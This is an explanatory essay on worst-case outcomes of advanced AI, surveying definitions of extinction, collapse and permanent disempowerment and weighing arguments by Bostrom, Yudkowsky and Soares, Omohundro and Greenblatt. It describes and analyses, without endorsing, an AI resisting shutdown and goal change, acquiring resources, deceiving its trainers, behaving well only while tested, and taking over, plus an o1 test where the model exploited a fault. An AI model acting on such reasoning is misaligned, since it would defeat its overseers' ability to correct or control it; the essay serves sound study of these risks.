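# Worst-Case Outcomes of Advanced AI: Extinction, Collapse and Permanent Disempowerment

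## What extinction, collapse and permanent disempowerment mean

The worst-case outcomes of advanced AI are extinction, collapse and permanent disempowerment. Extinction means that AI causes the death of every human. Collapse means that it causes civilisation to fall and the survivors never rebuild. Permanent disempowerment means that AI leaves people alive but with no say over their future and no way to regain it. In 2023 many leading technologists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) cites that statement in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes of human extinction, and adds that many research leaders consider extinction from AI highly unlikely.

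This disagreement is partly about AI and partly about what words mean. Someone who warns that AI could "destroy humanity" may mean that everyone dies, or that people go on living comfortably while machines make all the important decisions. A good argument that the second could happen can fail to support the first.

### Existential catastrophe

The umbrella term for these outcomes is existential catastrophe, which means an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, or cuts it drastically and permanently, whether or not people survive. An existential risk is a risk of such an event. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the idea by sorting risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. Existential risks threaten all of humankind, and the bad outcome would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and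 drastically curtail its potential". By Bostrom's definition, a world war with conventional weapons would not qualify, and neither would a Nazi-style regime that lasts a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

His extinction scenarios already included one about a badly programmed superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Its makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and to do so it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing them in the process.

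Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, replaced his first classification with one built around "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the maximum possible. It has four classes:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there. Unrecovered collapse belongs here.
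- Flawed realisation: humanity gets there, but in a way that yields only a small part of the possible value and that nobody can put right.
- Subsequent ruination: a good start, which later events spoil for ever.

Bostrom points out that the first two classes are purely descriptive, while the other two require a judgement about what is valuable. Most futures in which AI systems run the world and people survive would count as flawed realisation, if they count as existential catastrophes at all, so deciding whether they do requires a value judgement as well as evidence about AI.

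The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", as quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) divides such catastrophes into three forms. Extinction leaves a world without humans, and unrecoverable collapse leaves a world without civilisation. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation is intact but locked into a terrible form, with little or no value.

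*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) finds that defining "existential catastrophe" as extinction alone would be simpler but too narrow, because it would leave out outcomes that analysts fear just as much, such as a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to rule the whole world permanently. The paper also qualifies the term "extinction". Humanity will die out eventually in any case, if only when the universe runs down, so the catastrophe has to be *premature* extinction. The disappearance of Homo sapiens also need not be a loss if the species evolved into another that lived at least as well.

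Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth. Taken literally, this means humanity might not be extinct even if machines killed every person and then flourished. In the plainer, biological sense, human extinction is the death of every human being, whatever comes afterwards.

### Four ways a disaster can end

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use the biological definition and lay out the possible outcomes as branches. A process involving AI can lead to a disaster from which people recover, or to any of three permanent endpoints. Their term "irreversible" means nearly the same as Ord's "unrecoverable".

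| Outcome | Survivors | What people lose for good |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable disaster | Yes, though perhaps far fewer | Nothing that closes off a viable future |
| Unrecoverable collapse | Yes | The capacity to sustain or rebuild a civilisation |
| Permanent disempowerment | Yes, possibly everyone, possibly in comfort | Influence over the future, and any realistic way to regain it |
| Human extinction | None | Everything |

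The distance between the first row and the last is easy to underestimate. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, calculates in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. He estimates that the species could eventually recover from a population of a few thousand. Reducing 8 billion people to 8,000 would mean killing 99.9999 percent of them, and even that would not be extinction. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, extinction would require a catastrophe that eliminates virtually all humans in every environment they inhabit and leaves the rest unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. People's attempts to understand and counter the threat would also have to fail.

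Collapse is harder to define. Sienicki and Sienicki describe it as a large and lasting decline in the organisation, technology, economy and institutions that keep global civilisation going, and they decline to set a numerical threshold. They distinguish how long a collapse lasts from whether people can recover from it, since societies might stay poor and fragmented for centuries and still be able to rebuild. Recovery would not require survivors to recreate today's institutions. Bostrom thinks one might expect rebuilding even after a complete collapse, so anyone who predicts a permanent one needs to explain why recovery would not happen.

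Permanent disempowerment means that people lose the power to revise the rules or replace whoever is in charge, and cannot recover it. This could happen without a disaster. People might be numerous, healthy and rich, and might still hold elections and sign documents, while AI systems made every important decision and nobody had a realistic way to change that. Delegating decisions to doctors, pilots and central banks is not disempowerment, because people keep the power to change those arrangements.

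Permanent disempowerment fits Ord's scheme badly, because his third form is a terrible world with little or no value, and a comfortable, powerless humanity may not be terrible. Sienicki and Sienicki count permanent disempowerment as existential only if people lose enough agency to curtail humanity's potential, and they concede that this involves a judgement about which kinds of influence matter. Someone who thinks a good future requires people to steer it will call the comfortable case a catastrophe, but someone who cares mainly about how well lives go may not.

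All three endpoints are permanent by definition, but nobody can observe permanence at the time. Greaves gives the example of a worldwide totalitarian takeover aided by AI. People living through it would naturally call it an existential catastrophe, yet there would remain some chance that the dictatorship turned out to be short-lived. Similarly, a century without recovery from a collapse would be evidence, but not proof, that the next century would bring no recovery either.

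The endpoints can also overlap. Machines might control the survivors of a collapsed civilisation, and extinction is also a loss of human agency in the broad sense, since no one is left to influence anything. The probabilities of the separate endpoints therefore can't simply be added together. If a hypothetical forecaster gives 5 percent to extinction and 8 percent to permanent loss of human influence, including extinction, the total is 8 percent, not 13.

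### Loss of control, takeover and misalignment

Three further terms describe how the world might reach an endpoint, and writers often use them as if they were endpoints themselves.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses nearly this definition, with regaining control "either extremely costly or impossible". Other definitions are much broader. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down "a model". One company's failure to shut down one system could meet the European definition but fall far short of the international one. *Reframing AI Loss of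 Control* (2026) attributes some of the confusion to much of the literature never explaining what being in control means.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the international definition of loss of control and adds in a footnote that permanent loss of control will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe, but is likely to lead to futures ranging from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity. If regaining control is possible but very costly, the outcome may be a recoverable disaster.

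An AI takeover, the seizure of effectively all power by AI systems acting against their developers' intentions, is one form of loss of control. Barrett and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. They also distinguish a quick, overt takeover from a slow accumulation of weaknesses that reaches a trigger point. A dictator who uses obedient AI to rule the world permanently would be a separate case, because a very small number of people would still be in charge.

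An AI system is misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers intended. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but a misaligned system may be too weak to do much harm. A system that works as its developers intended can still do great harm if someone misuses it.

### Why one step does not establish a pathway

These distinctions determine what someone predicting one of these outcomes has to show. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the path from an AI-related hazard to a permanent endpoint into steps: the hazard causes serious effects in the real world, the effects spread, people's attempts to intervene fail, the damage reaches the scale of a civilisation, and survival or recovery fails. Each step needs its own argument, and evidence for one does not support the whole chain. If an AI system resisted shutdown in a test, researchers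 would learn something about the early steps, but nothing about whether farmers on a remote island would outlive a global disaster.

Permanent disempowerment can follow a different chain: authority passes to AI systems, human agency erodes, and the means of restoring it disappear. There is no civilisation-wide catastrophe anywhere in it. The probability of an existential outcome therefore has two parts, which one can write as

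P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Here E is any of the three endpoints, C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe related to AI, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints after such a catastrophe. If, again using invented numbers, the catastrophe has a probability of 10 percent and Q is 90 percent, the first part, the chance of a catastrophe followed by an endpoint, is 1 percent. If there is also a 4 percent chance of reaching an endpoint without a catastrophe, the total is 5 percent, and an analyst who considered only catastrophes would miss most of the risk. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate any of these quantities.

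Sceptics can misuse the scheme as easily as alarmists can. Breaking one link lowers the risk from that pathway but not from the others. It would also be a mistake to arrive at a tiny overall risk by multiplying modest probabilities for each step as if the steps were independent, because a single weakness can defeat several safeguards at once.

### Why people rank the endpoints differently

People who agree on the probability of every outcome can still disagree about which is worst. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the second ends human history. Bostrom's rough estimate is that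 extinction would prevent at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives of normal length, if the Earth would otherwise stay habitable for another billion years and support at least a billion people at a time.

Parfit held a further-loss view, on which extinction is bad both because of how people die and because of everything that would then never exist. Equivalence views deny the second reason and hold that extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about. On these views, nothing bad need have happened if everyone freely chose to have no children and humanity died out, but the violent death of eight billion people would be an unsurpassed horror because of what it did to them. Pro-extinctionists hold that a world without people would be better, some because of the suffering in human lives and some because of what humans do to other species. Most of them still reject killing as a means. All three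 camps can therefore condemn an AI that murders everyone, though for partly different reasons.

These views rank the other endpoints differently. On an equivalence view, a disaster that kills four billion people but from which civilisation recovers looks far worse than a comfortable, permanent disempowerment in which nobody dies early. On a further-loss view, the disempowerment may be worse if a powerless humanity never achieves most of what it could have. Bostrom regards his non-extinction classes as comparable in seriousness to extinction. Greaves adds that people who give strong priority to reducing suffering are less likely to think extinction bad at all, and some of them consider a future with suffering on a vast scale, known as a suffering risk, worse than extinction.

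### Five positions

There are roughly five positions on where advanced AI might lead. Some researchers argue that loss of control would end in human extinction. Others think AI systems could take control and leave people alive. A third position is that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any takeover, as AI gradually replaces people in the economy, culture and government. A fourth concerns the collapse of civilisation, where the long-term outcome would depend largely on whether the survivors rebuilt. The fifth is that none of these outcomes is likely enough to expect.

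People who hold these positions disagree about whether advanced AI systems would seek control, whether a system that sought it could defeat humanity and then kill everyone, and whether warnings would come early enough for anyone to change course. They also disagree about how much to infer from p(doom), a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe, because people who give one have different catastrophes in mind.

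## The case that loss of control ends in human extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are the best-known proponents of the view that AI would kill everyone. The central claim of their book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), is that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Lawfare).

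This claim is conditional. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban the technology, so they don't regard the outcome as settled. MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter statement of the same position, allows that a safe superintelligence may be possible in principle. It also says that without an aggressive near-term policy response, MIRI's research leadership would put the probability of human extinction above 90 percent. *Book Review*, a largely sympathetic response to the book, would add "probably" before "dies".

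### The argument in four premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Someone builds a superintelligence.
2. Training does not reliably give it the goals that its developers intended.
3. A world without people serves the goals it ends up with better than a world with people in it.
4. It is able to bring that world about.

If all four premises are true and the system acts on its goals, everyone dies. Someone who rejects only premise 3 may still expect an AI takeover, but one that people could survive.

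MIRI defends premise 1 by arguing that AI progress will not stop at the human level. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Developers can enlarge an AI system by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. MIRI also expects AI systems to speed up AI progress, a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion. One of its examples is AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no knowledge of the board game Go and, without studying human games, played better than any human within three days.

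Go, however, has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play against itself millions of times and learn from every result. Scientific research and politics don't allow this kind of practice, so Go is weak evidence about how quickly AI would pass human ability in those fields.

### Why intelligence might not bring good goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued against relying on a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out what is right and then do it. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps with a final one. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent can use that skill to pursue any goal, so a superintelligence could in principle care about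 nothing except calculating the decimals of pi.

Some philosophers think that anyone who fully understood the moral truths would be moved to act on them. Bostrom answers that his thesis could hold even if they are right, because a machine might be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral truths fully. Such a machine would be just as powerful even if philosophers declined to call it fully rational.

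Bostrom returned to the thesis in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), his replies to critics in the book rely on the possibility of an AI whose final goals stay stable and override everything else. But the thesis is only about which minds could exist, not which ones developers will produce. Bostrom accepts that a superintelligence could also value human welfare, although he suspects that one that values only the decimals of pi would be easier to build. The orthogonality thesis therefore removes a reason for comfort, but premise 2 needs separate support.

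### "Grown, not crafted"

That support comes from how developers make modern AI systems, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe as "grown, not crafted". Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but a large language model consists of billions of numbers that an automatic process adjusts repeatedly until the model's outputs score better. Developers design this process, but they do not write the mechanisms it produces and understand little of how those mechanisms work. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who compares designing the learning algorithm to designing the principle of evolution.

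Training scores what a system does and cannot directly score why it does it, so two systems with different goals could behave identically in training and receive the same score. MIRI's main illustration is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an organism's genes, but it did not produce people who care above all about spreading their genes. It gave them, among other things, a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition before junk food existed. MIRI expects AI systems to acquire similar stand-ins for the intended goal. Pursuing these would produce the intended behaviour during training, but different behaviour once the system was capable enough to find options that nobody had foreseen.

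As Cold Takes explains in *Why Would AI Aim to Defeat Humanity?*, trainers who are misinformed or confused will sometimes penalise an accurate answer and reward one that deceived them. This can teach a system to look good to its trainers rather than to be honest.

MIRI divides the difficulty of alignment into outer alignment, which is choosing the right goal, and inner alignment, which is getting any chosen goal into the system at all. It regards inner alignment as the more fundamental problem because it thinks developers are still far from being able to give a system a goal they have chosen.

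It is unclear how far the comparison with evolution applies to AI. Natural selection had no foresight and could not inspect early humans and change the procedure if they were turning out badly. Developers can do something like this with AI, and MIRI concedes that their methods are much less random than natural selection. MIRI replies that good behaviour in a test reveals little about a system that can detect that it is being tested, and that developers may get only one try with a superintelligence.

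*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument by a writer who agrees with about half of the book, raises a different difficulty. Training makes some behaviour dependable, so a current AI asked what two plus two is will answer four every time. Other behaviour is much less dependable, and chatbots have threatened users despite their developers' efforts. A good outcome might require only the reliability that developers already achieve on easy questions, or it might require something much harder. The reviewer was unsure, both before and after reading the book, whether developers could shape an AI's wants well enough to keep people alive. That seems a fair verdict, because the book's evidence makes unintended goals plausible but does not establish that they are nearly certain.

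### Why a harmless goal could make control useful

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. It is a reason to think that an AI with an unintended goal would come into conflict with people, even if the goal sounded trivial.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early statement of the idea. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, described a set of tendencies that advanced AI systems would have unless something counteracted them. His example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The reasoning, which he also set out in a conference talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) and in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), goes as follows:

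- **Continued operation.** If someone switches the robot off, it plays no more chess. By its own standard that is a very bad result, so it has a reason to prevent it.
- **The same goal.** If someone gives the robot a different goal, its future will contain less good chess. It therefore has a reason to protect its present goal from change.
- **Copies.** If the robot copies itself onto other machines, the loss of any one copy matters less.
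- **Self-improvement.** If the robot makes its algorithms more efficient or learns faster, it plays better chess from then on.
- **Resources.** The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would buy chess books and tutors.

The robot could value its own survival only as a means to more chess, so the argument doesn't depend on a fear of death or a lust for power. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the point about shutdown, while adults in his audiences had stood up and screamed at him about it.

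Bostrom restated the idea as a general thesis about intelligent agents and included better technology among the useful means. He added that other considerations can outweigh a convergent instrumental reason. An agent that can't easily gather resources, or that faces rivals of similar strength, may find that gathering them isn't worth it. An agent might even deliberately change its own final goals, for instance so that others would trust it to keep a bargain. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" for similar reasons. His example is that most people file tax returns to stay out of trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so.

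Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous because it makes plans about the whole world and its goal includes games it has not yet played. Stockfish, the top chess AI, searches only through chess moves. Its search contains nothing about computers, electricity or people, so it does nothing to stop anyone from switching it off. MIRI uses Stockfish to illustrate goal-oriented behaviour without human-like desires, because it plays relentlessly to win and changes its plans whenever an opponent gets in the way. Omohundro's argument, however, applies to AI systems only to the extent that they plan about the wider world and have goals that extend beyond the current task.

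### From takeover to extinction

Even if instrumental convergence holds, it gives more direct reason to expect a takeover than extinction. An AI pursuing resources and freedom from interference would have a reason to take control away from people, but it could leave them alive. The argument for extinction therefore adds three reasons why people would die, none of which involves hatred.

**People could threaten the AI.** They could switch it off, change its goals or build a rival. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence that wanted only to calculate the decimals of pi would in many situations have a reason to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goals, and that these threats might include people. This reason alone doesn't imply extinction. An AI that already controlled the world's computers, factories and weapons might have little to fear from the survivors, and could keep them harmless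 by denying them advanced technology. The threat leads to extinction only if killing everyone takes fewer resources or is more certain to work than guarding them indefinitely.

**Humanity's matter and energy have other uses.** Bostrom says that people "certainly constitute physical resources", but the land, water, minerals and sunlight that keep them alive would be far more useful to an AI than their bodies. Eight billion people weigh roughly half a billion tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the mass of the Earth. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) argues that more resources help with nearly every goal, so a superintelligence would by default have an incentive to acquire the ones that humanity now uses.

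Bostrom argues that even a machine with a modest goal could keep using resources after achieving it. His example is an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use additional resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification. Each check is worth less than the last but still more than nothing, so the agent carries on as long as it has no better use for its effort. This reasoning applies to an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected value, and for which using extra resources has no relevant downside. An agent built to stop once its result was good enough would behave differently.

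**Industry could destroy the conditions for life as a side effect.** Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. If an AI covered enough of the planet with factories and computers, the Earth could become too hot for people, even if the AI did not intend to harm them. The Argument mentions waste heat as one way people could die, along with an AI using up the oxygen in the atmosphere for some other purpose. Soares said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that if AIs do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". People have often treated other species this way, such as by clearing a forest for farmland without wanting to harm the animals in it.

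An AI that took control might kill people because they threatened it, or as a side effect of its industry. The side effect is the stronger reason to expect extinction, because the AI could remove the threat by making people powerless, but its industry could still make the Earth uninhabitable. To keep people alive, the AI would have to limit its industry or build and maintain somewhere for them to live, and it would need a reason to do so.

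A simple inequality shows how much depends on that reason. Suppose an AI has already taken control and judges everything by its own goals. Let V be the value to it of using the Earth with no regard for people, c the fraction of that value it would lose by keeping them alive, and w the value it places on their survival. It keeps people alive only if

w > c × V

The value w that an AI places on human survival could include people's usefulness to it as well as any concern for their welfare. If w is exactly zero, people die if their survival hinders the AI's other goals even slightly. If w is even slightly above zero, the outcome depends on how much their survival hinders those goals. The argument for extinction therefore requires an AI whose goals give people almost no weight, not just one whose goals differ from its developers' intentions. Arguments that AIs might spare people focus on this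 requirement.

### Why people would not be worth keeping

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for each half of that requirement. *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the book's website, makes two relatively central points: humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and AI is unlikely to care about people even a little.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* that an AI could satisfy values such as truth and beauty more efficiently without humans. They are responding to the hope that an AI that valued truth, beauty or curiosity would keep humans around because humans produce those things. Their example is an AI that loved symmetry. Human bodies are roughly symmetrical, and people make many symmetrical car wheels, but the AI could rearrange the same atoms into more symmetrical things, or into factories that made such things faster. They claim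 the same applies to truth and beauty, but is easier to overlook because the words sound pleasant.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI that needed humans would have no reason to keep the people now alive, or to let them live freely. It could clone the most suitable person and store the copies using few resources. They compare this with how people treat chickens. People want eggs and have no better way to get them, so they have built factory farms and bred chickens that lay faster than their ancestors did. Chickens get better treatment only where someone with some power cares about them, and wanting eggs does not make people care.

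The comparison is a good one, but it does not lead to extinction. Farmers keep billions of chickens alive because they are useful. An AI that found humans useful in the same way would leave them permanently disempowered and might cause suffering on a vast scale. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this unlikely, since better technology would remove the need for humans, much as synthetic meat may one day reduce the need for cows. Still, the efficiency argument mainly shows that being useful would not keep people healthy and free. To conclude that they would be dead, one must also accept that the AI would not care about them at all. The evidence for that is the argument about training, which leaves a good deal of doubt.

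### Whether it could be done

Premise 4 is that a superintelligence could bring about a world without people. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict between a superintelligence and humanity to a modern military fighting an army from the 1800s, and to humanity's dominance over other animals. A reviewer in The Argument considers this the strongest part of their book, but prefers a comparison with parents and small children. Five-year-olds who plan to steal biscuits don't know which clues will give them away, because they don't know what adults know. People who tried to contain a superintelligence might be in the same position. The reviewer also doubts that people would follow a good containment plan if they had one, because they already readily run AI-written code without checking it.

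AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* records two replies to the comparison with animals. One is that insects live almost everywhere without being very intelligent, and the other is that a calculator is better at sums than anyone alive but dominates nobody. The calculator is a weak counterexample, because a superintelligence would exceed people at far more than sums. The insects show that a species can flourish without much intelligence, but flourishing is different from controlling what happens to everyone else.

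The middle of the book is a fictional scenario. As The Argument describes it, a superintelligent AI releases a virus that spreads easily and seems mild, but causes hundreds of rare cancers, which people then need the AI's help to cure. Yudkowsky and Soares mean to show that the most intelligent party in a conflict has many ways to win, including ways its opponents have not thought of. They do not predict that this scenario will happen, and a story can't establish that any particular route is physically possible or would kill everyone.

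Premise 4 also affects when an AI would act. Bostrom points out that his pi-calculating agent might cooperate with people as long as cooperation produced the most decimals. If it came to expect more decimals from destroying humanity, it would stop cooperating at once. On this view, years of helpfulness would be poor evidence about what the same system would do with much more power.

### A version that ends in disempowerment

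There is also an academic version of the argument, which concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. This version counts extinction as one form of disempowerment. It has four substantive premises:

1. By 2100, humanity will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering it.
2. If humanity is able to build such AI, it will.
3. If humanity builds such AI, at least some of it will be misaligned.
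4. If some of it is misaligned, some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.

Here an AI is "capable" of disempowering humanity if it would succeed when it tried, so the conclusion follows almost automatically. This definition keeps the logic simple, but accepting the first premise means already accepting that the AI would win if it tried.

In this version, an AI might cause extinction without being superintelligent if it exceeded people in a few important areas, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy. This version also gives more weight to the number of developers. As computing power gets cheaper and new methods spread, many companies and governments might be able to build dangerous AI within a few decades, and a single misaligned system could cause the disaster. But a world with many powerful AI systems might also contain many that would resist the misaligned one.

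The argument can be used to estimate the probability of disempowerment. If someone gives each of the four premises an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. To reach 90 percent, the same person would need to give each premise about 97 percent. The result is a lower bound because humanity might also lose control in other ways, for example if someone deliberately built an AI to seize power.

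This version of the argument needs one more step to reach extinction. The reasons given are that killing everyone would be a simple way to prevent interference, and that an AI that did not depend on human labour would have no obvious reason to keep people alive. Someone who accepted the 41 percent figure but gave this last step a 50 percent chance would put the probability of extinction by this route at about 20 percent.

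### What the book assumes

According to a review in The Argument, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues at length that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, that it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and that every existing plan to prevent this will fail. The review finds that the book also relies on two other claims, which it barely defends.

One assumption behind the argument is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it the ability to form and pursue long-term goals. Many people who are less worried than Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a much better version of ChatGPT that could help cure cancer but would have no aims beyond answering the question. If developers could build that and stop there, premises 2 and 3 would be much weaker.

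MIRI argues for this assumption in *The Problem*, which holds that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour. Anything that completes a long and difficult project must keep going and adjust its plans as obstacles appear. This is a good reason to expect a system to persist within a task, but a weaker reason to expect it to have goals that outlast the task and set it against the people who assigned it. Commercial pressure may matter more than the theory, since companies are already trying to build AI "employees" that act independently, and somebody may build one even if a safe question-answering machine is possible.

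The other assumption is that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs. Yudkowsky argues that if a plane has an even chance of crashing, it should be grounded before engineers investigate. The Argument replies that people have learned a great deal in recent years from watching AI systems try to deceive them, and it calls the idea that a laboratory might stumble into superintelligence overnight the weakest part of the book. This disagreement is mostly about what to do, since a person could favour waiting and still agree that an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone.

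Each of these claims depends on a question that one can examine separately:

| Claim | Question that tests it |
|---|---|
| Someone builds a superintelligence | Whether AI progress will go that far, which many who expect none of the worst outcomes doubt |
| Training does not reliably produce the intended goals, and the system pursues long-term goals of its own | Whether advanced AI systems would seek control |
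| A world without people serves those goals best | Whether an AI in control would have any reason to leave people alive |
| The system is able to bring that world about | Whether an AI could defeat humanity and then kill everyone |
| Waiting for more evidence is too dangerous | Whether warnings would come in time to change course |

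## The case that AIs could take control and leave people alive

Some researchers think that misaligned AIs could well take over, but doubt that everyone would then die. They accept that an AI with complete power and no reason to keep people alive would probably end up killing everyone. But they think keeping people alive would take so small a share of the AI's resources that even a very weak reason would be enough, and that an AI might easily have one.

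The main statement of this view is Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people alive at the time will die, and there is about a 25 percent chance of extinction. He calls the notes speculative and low-effort. He also doubts that estimates of the death toll should change what many people do, because survivors would be disempowered and the future would probably be much worse either way.

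Greenblatt uses "extinction" to mean that everyone is dead within 300 years of the takeover, as a result of it. He also counts people as dead if an AI, without their informed consent, alters their minds so much that they become extremely different people.

### What it would cost to keep people alive

An AI that wanted as many resources as possible would try to reach other galaxies. The expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, so the AI would lose some by delaying. Keeping people alive would cause a delay, because the AI would have to protect them before its industry made the Earth uninhabitable. Greenblatt estimates that the delay would probably last less than a month and very likely less than a year. The AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach.

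In the online discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he describes how an AI might keep people alive. It would expand its industry at full speed until it could build shelters, move people into them, and then continue expanding, even if that boiled the oceans. Leaving the Earth intact would cause a longer delay, which he puts at under three years and probably under one, but the AI might still lose only about a billionth of the resources it could otherwise obtain. Once people were safe, giving them a whole star would take far fewer resources than the AI would lose through the delay.

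In the previous section's inequality, w > c × V, c is the fraction of V that an AI would lose by sparing people. If V covers all the resources the AI could ever reach, Greenblatt's estimate puts c below one billionth.

A small c is not enough on its own, because V is enormous. One commenter points out that a billionth of the reachable galaxies might still be an entire galaxy, with around a hundred billion stars. Another reader suggested imagining an AI that values each star at 1,000 points and each living person at 1 point. Eight billion people would be worth as much to this AI as 8 million stars, so it would give up the solar system to keep people alive, but it would not give up a galaxy.

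Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of care, in which the AI is willing to use a billionth of whatever resources it has on people. He thinks people often care in this way, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critic thinks this is a human quirk that an advanced AI is unlikely to share. Their disagreement matters more than the exact length of the delay. If an AI values people at a fixed amount, it is less likely to spare them the more of the universe it can reach. If it sets aside a fixed share of its resources for them, how much it can reach makes no difference.

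### A little sunlight

Some people who favour faster AI development argue more crudely that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replies that an AI wouldn't necessarily spare the Earth just because it could easily do so. If an AI enclosed the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures all its light, it would lose slightly less than half a billionth of the energy by leaving a hole for sunlight to reach the Earth. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French businessman, is about $77, and Arnault won't necessarily send a stranger $77 just because he can easily afford it.

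Yudkowsky also considers whether people could buy the sunlight. According to the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In his example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour to supply itself with 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, while Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps them for Sylvania's hot dogs, they need only 25 and 45 hours. But the law only compares trading with not trading, and Freedonia might do better still by taking Sylvania's land. Horses could still work after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the price of their hay. Similarly, an AI would gain more from trading with people than from taking their sunlight only if they produced more for it than it could produce with that sunlight.

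Yudkowsky assumes in his reply that at least one superintelligence would want all the sunlight. He expects this because companies profit from AIs that keep trying. In a security test, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model found another fault that let it start the program itself, and it instructed the program to output the answer. This shows persistence within a task, but it doesn't show that an AI would want all the Sun's energy.

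Yudkowsky says he is refuting only the argument from the solar system's size, and that a superintelligence that wanted people to live would not need a large solar system to sustain them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. He and Greenblatt therefore roughly agree that keeping people alive would take few resources, but they disagree about whether an AI would want to use them that way.

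### Why an AI might pay, and why it might not

An AI might spare people because its training led it to care slightly about them, or because someone else gave it a reason to. It might meet aliens who would trade for living humans, or keep people alive in case it met such aliens later. Greenblatt also includes acausal trade, in which agents that can never communicate each do something the other wants, because each can predict how the other reasons. For example, if humans kept control in other branches of reality, they might reward AIs there on the understanding that AIs here would spare people. Of the chance that an AI would have a reason to spare people, he attributes about 60 percent to trade and 40 percent to the AI's own care, though he is unsure of the split.

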